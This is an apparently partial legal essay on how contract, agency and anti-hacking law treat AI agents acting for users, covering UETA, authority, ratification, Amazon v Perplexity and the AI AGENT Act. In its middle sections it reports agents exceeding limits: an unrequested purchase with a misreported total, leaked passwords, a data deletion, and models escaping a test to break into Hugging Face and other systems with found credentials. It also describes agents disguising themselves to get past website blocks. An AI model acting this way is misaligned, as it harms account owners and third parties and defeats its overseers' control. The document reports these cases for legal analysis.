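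Maria might have a technical argument that section 14 of UETA does not apply if she normally approved every contract and the agent skipped her this time. The section covers automated transactions, which UETA defines as those in which an individual does not review one side's acts or records "in the ordinary course". The argument would probably not help her much, because the supplier could still rely on ordinary contract law, though it could not cite section 14 as an express answer to the objection that nobody intended the deal.

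**Signature.** Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a sale for $500 or more generally requires a signed writing. An electronic signature will do, but UETA defines it as something a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign". The agent is not a person, and Maria had no intent to sign when it acted at 2.10 a.m. The best answer is that she adopted the signature process in advance, when she connected the account and told the agent to sign. The example of the reordering computer supports this, since the drafters treat both the order and the signature on it as the owner's.

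The case would be harder if Maria had connected the account only so that the agent could send documents for her *customers* to sign. The drafters accept that a person can use a signing key to gain access to something without intending to sign. But between merchants, a written confirmation can replace the missing signature if the recipient has reason to know what is in it and does not object in writing within ten days. The completed copy in Maria's mailbox may count as such a confirmation, so she could lose her defence by not reading her email.

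If Maria denies the signature, the supplier has to show that it was her act. Under section 9, he can use the service's security procedure as evidence, including the login and any emailed code, but the procedure creates no presumption in his favour. The log does not show whether Maria, her agent or a thief clicked the button. Her agent's click counts as hers, but a thief's does not, so if Maria proves that her agent signed, she helps to prove the supplier's case. A token that named the agent as acting for her would also help him.

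The contract names the firm, not Maria, so her act must also be attributed to the firm. If the firm is a company, ordinary agency law does this. Maria is a person acting for the firm, and as its owner and manager she presumably has authority to buy packaging. The AI agent's click is Maria's act because the AI agent is her tool, and her act binds the firm because she is its legal agent. If the contract had named only Maria and the supplier had never heard of the firm, she would generally be personally liable on it.

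On these facts, the firm owes the supplier $48,000 for the packaging, whichever legal theory a court applies. A human buyer with the same instructions would also have bound the firm.

### How far agency law helps

Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, which he calls "not mere tools, but actors". He does not ask courts to apply agency law to them directly. An AI agent may have information that its user lacks, misjudge the limits of its authority, serve someone else's interests, or pass work to other agents. Principals traditionally respond to such problems with rewards, supervision and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on software. Financial rewards might not change how a program pursues its goal, a person may be unable to keep up with its actions, and it is unclear how anyone would fine it. He concludes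 that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and rules to divide liability among the people who build, operate and use them.

Desai and Riedl agree that agency law does not apply directly, but they argue that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects third parties, such as Maria's supplier, whom agency law also protects. They also think he gives up too quickly on controlling agents. Even if penalties do not work on software, other methods may, because an AI agent has to act through interfaces that other companies design, and these can block or limit its requests. This is a fair point about software in general, but an interface restrains an agent only in the ways its designers thought to include, and Railway's did not block the command that deleted PocketOS's data.

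Desai and Riedl also worry that comparing software with human agents, and talking as though it had intentions and duties, may lead people to accept it as a legal person with its own liability shield. The companies that use it could then avoid responsibility, much as Air Canada tried to.

Other scholars object to the analogy itself. According to Kolt's survey of the debate, Anthony Bellia argues that if the law treated bots as agents with actual authority, the relationship would no longer be recognisable as agency. Shawn Bayern thinks that agency law needlessly complicates the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected. Samir Chopra and Laurence White take a middle position, arguing that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

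Simon Chesterman's objection is the most serious because it leads to the opposite conclusion. A principal is not bound by acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. This rule is workable for human agents because an agent who oversteps is usually liable instead. An AI agent is most likely to overstep when it is highly autonomous and hard to predict. In such a case, treating it as a legal agent could release Maria and leave the supplier with a claim against a program that owns nothing, whereas treating it as a tool would leave the loss with Maria, who chose to use it.

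## When the agent goes beyond what it was allowed

An agent's credentials may or may not let it take an action, and its principal may or may not have allowed that action, so there are four combinations. The examples below all concern Maria's agent.

| | The system permits the act | The system refuses the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria has allowed it** | The agent signs the $48,000 packaging contract, as she told it to. | She sends the agent to buy toner from an online marketplace that blocks AI agents. |
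| **Maria has not allowed it** | The agent orders $3,000 worth of software, although she told it to buy nothing over $200 without asking. | The agent tries to order a $7,000 machine, and the card issuer declines because of the $5,000 limit. |

Most disputes about authority arise in the bottom left-hand cell, where the software company has an order, Maria has a bill for something she had ruled out, and the agent has no money to cover it. In the bottom right-hand cell nobody loses anything, though Maria may want to know that her agent attempted the purchase. The marketplace's refusal can also lead to a court case, but that dispute is between the marketplace and whoever built or sent the agent.

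### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using websites. He asked it to look for cheap eggs and gave it his logins for grocery delivery services. He didn't consider that this also let it use the credit cards he had saved with those services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

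Fowler had asked Operator only for a price comparison, but it placed an Instacart order that cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. In the version of his article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler wrote that Operator gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. The card company's alert, which did not depend on the agent, gave the correct total.

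OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI has since replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent. In its 2025 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promises that the new agent will also ask permission before "actions of consequence". A consumer guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes OpenAI as saying that these include purchases and that it trains the agent to refuse bank transfers.

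The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which the agent operates on a remote computer, has two separate checks. By default, the user has to approve each website before the agent uses it. The user can relax that setting, but consequential actions still need their own confirmation, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after the user leaves the conversation but pauses when it needs confirmation. An order should therefore wait until the user returns to confirm it. This works only if the software recognises that the next click is a purchase. With the eggs, the software either didn't recognise the purchase or didn't pause when it should have.

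### Actual authority

According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes its principal wants it done. A court could apply this to an AI agent by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed. Such a person would not have bought the eggs for Fowler. Fowler had allowed the agent to fill a basket so that he could see a total. Filling a basket is a step towards buying, but it is also an ordinary way to compare prices.

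The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that a user's settings and permission toggles could serve as evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do something may give it implied authority. Suppose Maria's agent makes purchases of $350, $280 and then $400, and lists each one in its weekly report. If she reads the reports and says nothing, a human buyer in the agent's place might reasonably conclude by the fourth purchase that she no longer cared about the $200 rule. If the buyer knows she has stopped reading the reports, he can't infer anything from her silence.

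Maria's $5,000 card limit would be weaker evidence of what she has allowed, because it is a setting for the card issuer, not an instruction to the agent.

### Is a login something an outsider can rely on?

The software company that took the $3,000 order could not have known about Maria's $200 rule. Apparent authority protects outsiders in this position. Under the Institute's definition, an agent "or other actor" has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. If Maria introduces a human buyer to a supplier and privately tells him to spend no more than $200, he can still bind her to a normal order above that limit.

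The buyer's own assurances are not enough to establish apparent agency. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. It also requires that the outsider was harmed by relying on the principal's conduct, which the Institute's definition does not require.

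Giving an agent a login is conduct by Maria, but the supplier doesn't see it. He sees an email from her address or her signature on a contract, and he concludes that she wrote or signed it. He has no belief about whether someone else may act for her, because he doesn't know that anyone else is involved. Apparent authority therefore fits badly when an agent uses its principal's own credential. The tool approach is simpler, since it treats the order as Maria's if her software sent it, regardless of her private spending rule.

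A court that preferred agency law could use the related rule of estoppel, which stops people from denying what they have led others to believe. Under the Institute's version, Maria is liable if she "intentionally or carelessly" caused the supplier to believe that the transaction was on her account, and he justifiably changed his position because of that belief. He has changed his position if he has already printed 5,000 boxes with the firm's name on them, but not if he received the order a minute ago and would lose nothing by cancelling it.

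Apparent authority makes more sense when the supplier knows he is dealing with software. Suppose Maria sets up a purchasing address at the firm's domain, with a footer that describes the sender as the firm's AI purchasing assistant. The address and footer are her conduct, but an email in which the agent claims it may sign for up to $100,000 is not, so the supplier can't rely on that claim alone. He would have a stronger case if the firm had paid three earlier orders of similar size without complaint. He might also rely on a recorded-delegation token that named Maria and the agent and listed what she had consented to, because his software could check the list before accepting an order.

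Baker McKenzie, another law firm, similarly expects the answer to depend on the permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave its agent, and on how the company presented the agent's authority to others. Frankfurt Kurnit says these questions are unsettled for consumers who send an agent to shop.

### Does keeping the goods ratify the purchase?

If Maria likes the $3,000 software, she can ratify the purchase. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority all along. This rule is unusual because Maria's decision on Friday can settle what her agent had power to do on Monday. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" as theory in *Ratification*.

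Keeping goods can amount to ratification, but only if the principal knows what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* instructs juries to look for a "conscious and affirmative decision", made with full knowledge of all relevant events. Suppose the agent orders $900 worth of mailing bags, and Maria's staff use half of them before she sees the invoice. She has not ratified the order, because she has not yet decided anything, although the firm would probably have to pay the value of the bags it used. If she then reads the invoice, realises that the agent broke her rule, and lets the staff keep using the bags, a court would probably treat that as ratification, which would bind her to the whole deal, including the price.

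The agent cannot ratify its own unauthorized purchase on the principal's behalf. If it answers the delivery notice with "All received, thank you", the supplier may be reassured, but the reply does not ratify the purchase, because it comes from the same software that exceeded its instructions. A principal who never looks at what her agent buys will therefore rarely ratify anything. The lack of ratification helps her only if the purchase was not already binding, and under the tool approach it usually was.

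Ratification also faces a technical obstacle, because it requires that the actor was, or at least claimed to be, the principal's agent. In the case the Institute's note reports, a marketing firm had sent an unlawful text message, and the recipient argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court held that they could not have, because the firm lacked the necessary relationship with them. An AI agent is not a legal agent, and it does not claim to be one when it signs as "Maria". A court would have to apply the rule loosely or treat the signature as Maria's own act, in which case there is nothing to ratify.

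### When a party can undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in electronic messages between the parties. If they have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, a party that followed it can undo the deal when the other party did not follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. For example, Maria and her supplier might agree that he will hold any order for more than 1,000 boxes until her firm confirms the quantity. If her agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000 and the supplier ships them without waiting, Maria can get out of the order, as long as her side followed the procedure. If the agent automatically confirms the wrong number, this rule does not help her, because the supplier followed the procedure too.

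The second rule, covered earlier, lets an individual undo an error made with someone else's program if, among other conditions, the program gave her no chance to correct it and she has not benefited. It might release a freelance designer who types $300 into a quotation form when she means $3,000, if Maria's agent accepts at once. She could not use the rule if the agent had first replied, "You have quoted $300. Is this correct?" The drafters wanted to encourage businesses to include such a check, so a business cannot remove the right in its terms. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, for instance, forbids the parties to vary the rule.

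The rule also covers information. If a buyer orders a report by mistake and learns what is in it, she has had the benefit and loses the right to undo the purchase under this rule, even if she deletes the report.

If Maria's own agent makes an error, she may have only the ordinary law of mistake to rely on. In American law, a party who alone was mistaken can generally escape the contract if she did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side knew of it, had reason to know of it, or would be enforcing an unconscionable bargain. This might help Maria with the 10,000 boxes. It is less likely to help with the $3,000 software, because the agent ordered the product it meant to order at the advertised price. Her complaint is that the agent had no authority to buy the software, a problem the law of mistake was not designed to address.

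### How authority ends

An agent's actual authority ends when the principal withdraws it or when the agent should realise that the principal would no longer want it to act. If Maria asks a human buyer to get one printer, his authority to buy printers ends once he has bought it. She can also revoke his authority earlier by telling him, even if she promised not to. However, special rules protect some powers that a principal gives as security for a debt.

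A principal's death or loss of capacity also ends an agent's actual authority, but under the Institute's rules only when the agent has notice of it. For loss of capacity, the agent must have notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. A written instrument, such as a durable power of attorney, can preserve a human agent's authority after the principal loses capacity. If the principal is a company, authority generally ends when the company ceases to exist or begins closing down.

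The notice rule is fair to human agents, who might otherwise be liable for acting without authority they thought they still had. An AI agent doesn't need this protection, and it is hard to say what would count as notice to it. A message in Maria's mailbox about her death might be enough if the agent has processed it. But if the rule applied literally to software, an agent that never received the news could keep its authority indefinitely. Treating the agent as a tool avoids that result but makes it hard to say who is using the tool, because Maria is dead and her executor may not know it is running.

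None of these events disables a credential. The cloud provider does not know that Maria has finished a project, told her agent to stop or suffered a stroke, so it will accept her API key until the key expires or someone cancels it. A login can outlast even a small task. Since 25 August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to sign in to websites in the cloud browser by typing their passwords into a form that OpenAI says the model never sees. Notebookcheck reported that the session remains on a computer at OpenAI afterwards, and the user has to clear the browser data to remove it. A user who wanted the agent to check one order may still be logged in to the shop when the next task starts.

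Outsiders may also be entitled to rely on authority that has ended. Under the Institute's rule, the loss of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A supplier who has taken weekly orders from Maria's purchasing assistant for a year has no reason to doubt the next one, even if she told the agent yesterday to stop. To protect herself, she would have to cancel the credential and write to the supplier. If she dies, the supplier can rely on the agent's authority until he or the agent has notice of her death, at least if a court applies the same rules to software. An unattended agent whose credentials still work could place many orders before then.

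### Lent, exceeded, found and taken credentials

In all these cases, Maria lent her agent the credential. The agent used it as told for the packaging contract but exceeded its permission with the $3,000 order. An agent can also find a credential that nobody gave it, or take one by breaking into a system. In either case, the credential's owner has not chosen to have the agent act for her.

Exceeding a permission and finding a credential are not always easy to tell apart. In an incident that the security company NordLayer described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to one access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for two other internal systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and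 sent its contents to an outside AI service. It had permission to use the token, but presumably nobody had meant it to send out the passwords. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that belonged to its principal but that nobody had given it for the task.

When an agent uses a stranger's credential, the law has little reason to treat the act as the stranger's. If someone else's agent finds Maria's e-signature login and signs a contract with it, the signature is no more hers than if a thief had signed, though she might face an estoppel argument if she had carelessly left the password where anyone could read it. Whoever runs the agent can give it a task, such as completing a test, but has no power to authorise the use of other people's accounts.

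In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking an internal test of their ability to attack computer systems. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that they had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI also found that its models had entered a few accounts during other evaluations. Modal Labs, a cloud company, said that the models had gained access to its systems, as Fortune (2026) confirmed. According to Gulf News, Modal said that its platform was intact and that the weakness was in something a customer had left exposed.

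OpenAI distinguishes the incidents involving the four accounts from the "platform-level compromise" at Hugging Face, where the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get test answers from the company's live database. Those incidents were smaller in scale, but the account owners had not given permission either.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own systems. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. It reported the four accounts based on its own review and promised to notify the services.

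The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, rated as critical a notice on its *Advisories* page dated 15 October 2026. Several AI developers had told the agency that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models used exposed credentials and overly permissive cloud settings to read business records, including personal data and confidential material. This went beyond what their tasks authorised, and in separate operations they found and used the same exposed credential again. None of the organisations noticed the access, which the developers discovered in internal reviews.

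CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations. A senior government official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded to the newspaper. One of the organisations was an IT services firm in Noida that did work for an American company, and the agents had been using information that the American company supplied. Another had stored important passwords as plain text. The official described the damage as relatively limited because the developers had caught the activity in time. That may be right, but if the organisations saw nothing, the assessment must rest largely on the developers' records.

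The press reports are less clear about payment credentials. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* lists payment API keys among what the AI models and agents breached. But the same advisory also covers a separate campaign in which criminals deliberately used AI tools against Indian organisations. Its account of weaknesses draws on both kinds of incident, so the keys may have been involved only in the criminal campaign.

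CERT-In recommends that companies give each run of an agent its own short-lived, limited identity, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. This would limit what the agent can do with a credential its principal gives it, but would not prevent it from using one it finds elsewhere. To guard against that, the agency wants developers to restrict which outside systems a test agent can reach, stop the agent automatically if it touches a third party's system or credentials without permission, and give an independent human operator the power to shut it down.

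## When a website refuses an agent its customer has sent

Maria tells her AI agent to buy toner from an online marketplace where she has an account. The marketplace will sell to Maria but blocks AI agents. If the agent gets past the block, has anyone broken the law?

Whether the website can refuse the agent depends partly on whether a customer can lend account access without the website's agreement. Perplexity, an AI company that makes a shopping agent, argues that the account belongs to the customer, who can choose how to use it. Customers can already let a browser fill in their address or a password manager log them in, and Perplexity sees an AI agent as one more program of this kind. Amazon argues that an account gives the customer access, but the store still decides whether anyone else may use the customer's login. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* describes the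 choice as treating the agent's maker like a browser or like a friend whom the user sends to shop.

### Shared passwords before AI agents

The two companies have fought mainly over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, they must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

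In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook's users had let a rival social network called Power into their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that once Facebook objected, the users' consent was no longer enough and Power also needed Facebook's permission. By that reasoning, Maria may give a friend her password, but the marketplace may tell the friend to stay out.

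The Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v United States* (2021). A police sergeant had broken his department's policy by looking up a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It treated access as a gate that is either up or down. But it did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too, so a website's rule against AI agents may or may not count.

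In 2016, the law professor Orin Kerr proposed a test for shared passwords. He argued that a website that gives someone a password-protected account gives rights to the account holder and her agents. Anyone else who has the password may use it only to act for her. If Maria asks a friend to log in and order toner, his access is authorised, but it isn't if he logs in again that night to read her old orders out of curiosity. Kerr's test depends on what the account holder wanted, so it is hard to reconcile with the veto that *Power Ventures* gave Facebook.

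### Comet and the March injunction

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The browser on the user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's servers directly.

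Browsers normally send websites a label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity decided not to use one that would show Amazon when an agent was active, and Amazon accused it of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon managed to block the Assistant at first. In October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet and identify its agents. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation". Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

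On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". As in *Power Ventures*, users could not give authorization on the company's behalf. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. Chesney put the order on hold for a week to let Perplexity ask the appeals court for a longer pause. The appeals court granted one, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 17 March.

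### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion at length, and its argument about the CFAA goes roughly like this:

1. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, including a company.
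2. To access a computer is to gain entry to it.
3. The Assistant can't be the one who gained entry, because "however advanced" it is, it is "a tool, not a person".
4. Perplexity is a company and so counts as a person, but on the evidence it did not gain entry either. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the Assistant is not enough.
5. The user's browser sent the requests to Amazon, at the user's direction. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

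The judges did not consider whether anyone had authorisation. This let them leave *Power Ventures* in place, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused mostly on permission.

They also worried that if Perplexity's shopping were a federal crime, an Amazon customer who sent the Assistant to buy something could be charged with conspiring in it or assisting it. Under the rule of lenity, courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

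The opinion's remark about tools and persons rules out the Assistant but doesn't decide between the user and Perplexity. The court decided that based on which computer communicated with Amazon. Air Canada's chatbot was not a person either, and its words were treated as the company's, not the customer's.

Still, the Assistant's status affected the result. Because it was not a person, its acts had to be attributed to someone who was, and the court attributed them to the user. Amazon was suing the maker, so its anti-hacking claim was likely to fail. Lawyers use much the same reasoning to make Maria pay under contracts her agent makes, but here it helps her agent gain access to the site. In this area of law, software may be better off than a person doing the same job. If Maria had hired a human shopper and Amazon had told him to keep out of her account, he would certainly be a "whoever", and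 under *Power Ventures* her consent would not be enough to protect him.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers a person who *causes* access. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because a company whose servers direct a browser where to go next arguably causes the visit.

The court tried to keep its decision narrow. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that its holding concerned only "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the record before it. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass). It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely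 to win on these claims.

### Amazon tries again

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that "its own servers contradicted", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Constantin adds that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. If the disputed statement was about which machines contact Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on that point.

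Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. Such a claim might survive because, if an employee used the Assistant on Amazon as part of her job, the Ninth Circuit's distinction between the user and the company would not separate her from Perplexity.

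The latest order dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December). Amazon still has to prove those claims. One possible reason the judge let them continue is that the Assistant relies more on Perplexity's computers when it runs on those devices, but that is a guess. In May, the judge had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

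### An agent that runs in the cloud

The August ruling fits an agent that works through a browser on the user's own computer. Many agents, including the one in ChatGPT's cloud browser, work on their maker's computers instead.

Suppose Maria tells an agent of this kind in January to reorder toner whenever the firm runs low. In June, while she is on holiday and her laptop is shut, the agent logs in to the marketplace from its maker's data centre. It is still a tool and not a person, but now the maker's computer contacts the marketplace without going through Maria's browser, and her only instruction is five months old. The Ninth Circuit had also noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", but that point is weaker for an agent that decides for itself when to order.

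A court could conclude that the maker gained entry this time. The Ninth Circuit left room for this when it declined to say whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. A court could also conclude that Maria gained entry. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, compares this to the *Cablevision* case, about a service that recorded television programmes for its customers on remote equipment. The court there held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button, as Maria did in January. But Goldman also points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, the brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through its own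 network addresses, which sounds a lot like an agent in a data centre.

Wu thinks the computer's location is the wrong test, since makers can move their software from one machine to another. He would presume that an agent doing a task for its user acts under that user's authorisation, wherever it runs. The presumption would fail if the website's operator showed that the maker had used the session for a project of its own. For example, Maria's authorisation would protect the maker of the agent that bought her toner, unless the maker also used the session to copy the store's prices for its own business.

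This better fits how people use agents, and it would give the same answer whether the agent ran on a laptop or in a data centre. It has trouble with an agent that malfunctions. Suppose Maria sends her agent to buy toner and, for no good reason, it reads through three years of her orders. Doing so helps neither with her errand nor with any plan of its maker's. Wu would treat the access as authorised unless the website could connect it to the maker's own aims. Under Kerr's test, a stand-in has only the right to act for the account holder, so the access might not be covered.

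The website also never sees the user's instruction, so it cannot easily tell whom the agent is acting for. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the information from the other side during a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon and Perplexity, but a small shop has to decide within a second or so whether to show the next page.

### What the website can still do

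Meta launched a personal AI agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon started blocking Muse without waiting for the courts. People who had asked Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent" that violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) first reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

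Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a system can store a customer's password where the model can't read it. Amazon might still reasonably object to the storage.

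This sort of block doesn't depend on the CFAA, but it works only if the website can recognise the agent. Meta has said that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", and the agent uses a real browser, so its visits look much like the customer's own. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with a public file called robots.txt, which lists programs by name and states which pages they may fetch. On 22 September Amazon's file listed 99 agents as barred from the entire site. Muse has no published name to list, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out, and agents can ignore the file anyway. In the Perplexity case, Amazon's engineers instead built what they called a "digital fingerprint" of Comet from its network traffic and browser data. An agent's maker can respond by changing the fingerprint.

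It is still uncertain whether bypassing such a block is lawful. Wu argues that Amazon's block on the Assistant was not a gate in *Van Buren*'s sense, because the customer's password still worked and Amazon objected only to her choice of software. He calls the block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". But the Supreme Court has not said which barriers count as gates, and an operator could reply that it built the block specifically to keep this software out.

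Terms of service are contracts, so the operator has a claim that does not depend on who "accessed" anything. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But Amazon made this contract with its shoppers, and a shopper's acceptance does not by itself bind Meta, the target of most of Amazon's complaints. Amazon could sue the shoppers, but they are its own customers, and it presumably made money from their purchases.

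It could also close their accounts. Amazon's terms allow this, although Wu found nothing in the record suggesting that the company had done it to anyone who used the Assistant. Closure would be a much more serious threat to Maria than a blocked purchase, because she could lose the account even for orders she places herself, and she may not have known how the software behaved. An operator could also try other claims against the agent's maker, such as copyright infringement or unjust enrichment, depending on what the agent took.

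Goldman doubts there is a clean solution. Website owners need some legal power to keep hostile programs out, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. If every site could set its own conditions on software and enforce them in court, ordinary people would have to check for permission before they visited. Yet Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't back them. Amazon also has an interest on both sides, because its Buy for Me feature sends an agent to buy from other companies' websites, though Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

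Some companies prefer to allow agents in under agreed terms. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, now offers agents a way to find products and check out on its own systems. Under such an arrangement, the merchant knows it is dealing with an agent, and the agent doesn't need to pass for a customer.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in Congress, would settle much of this in the user's favour, at least on the largest platforms. Senator Warner published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and later introduced the bill as S. 5051. Its full title is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act.

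The bill's central provision is what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls a right of delegation. A user could appoint a "custodial user agent", which the June draft defines as software she has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. The agent could make purchasing decisions and manage an account. The platform would have to let her delegate her access and would have to maintain an interface that such agents could use. According to Tech Policy Press, the draft counts a platform as large if it has at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. Maria could therefore insist on sending her agent to Amazon, but a small toner marketplace could still refuse it.

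In return, agents and their makers would have to meet new conditions. The bill would create duties over data use, privacy and security, resembling a fiduciary's, that users could not sign away. These would partly fill the gap in loyalty left when the law treats an agent as a tool. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and certify that they comply. According to CyberScoop, the June draft would also make them link each agent to the identity of its human operator and give users clear controls for granting and withdrawing permission. The FTC could remove a provider from its list for breaking the rules, but it could not stop platforms from dealing with it.

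Senator Warner's office (2026) said the draft would require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. An agent whose activity looks like the customer's own, as Muse's does, would presumably have to change. The draft leaves the technical standards for this to NIST. Tech Policy Press noted that the scheme depends on some things that were not yet in place, such as privacy and security protections for these exchanges.

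The bill has been introduced in the Senate but has no legal force yet (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Until Congress acts, Maria can send her agent to the marketplace, and the marketplace can keep trying to recognise and block it.

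## Payments made by an agent with someone's card or bank account

Once a shop lets Maria's agent in, the agent still has to pay, using her card or her bank login.

### How the money moves

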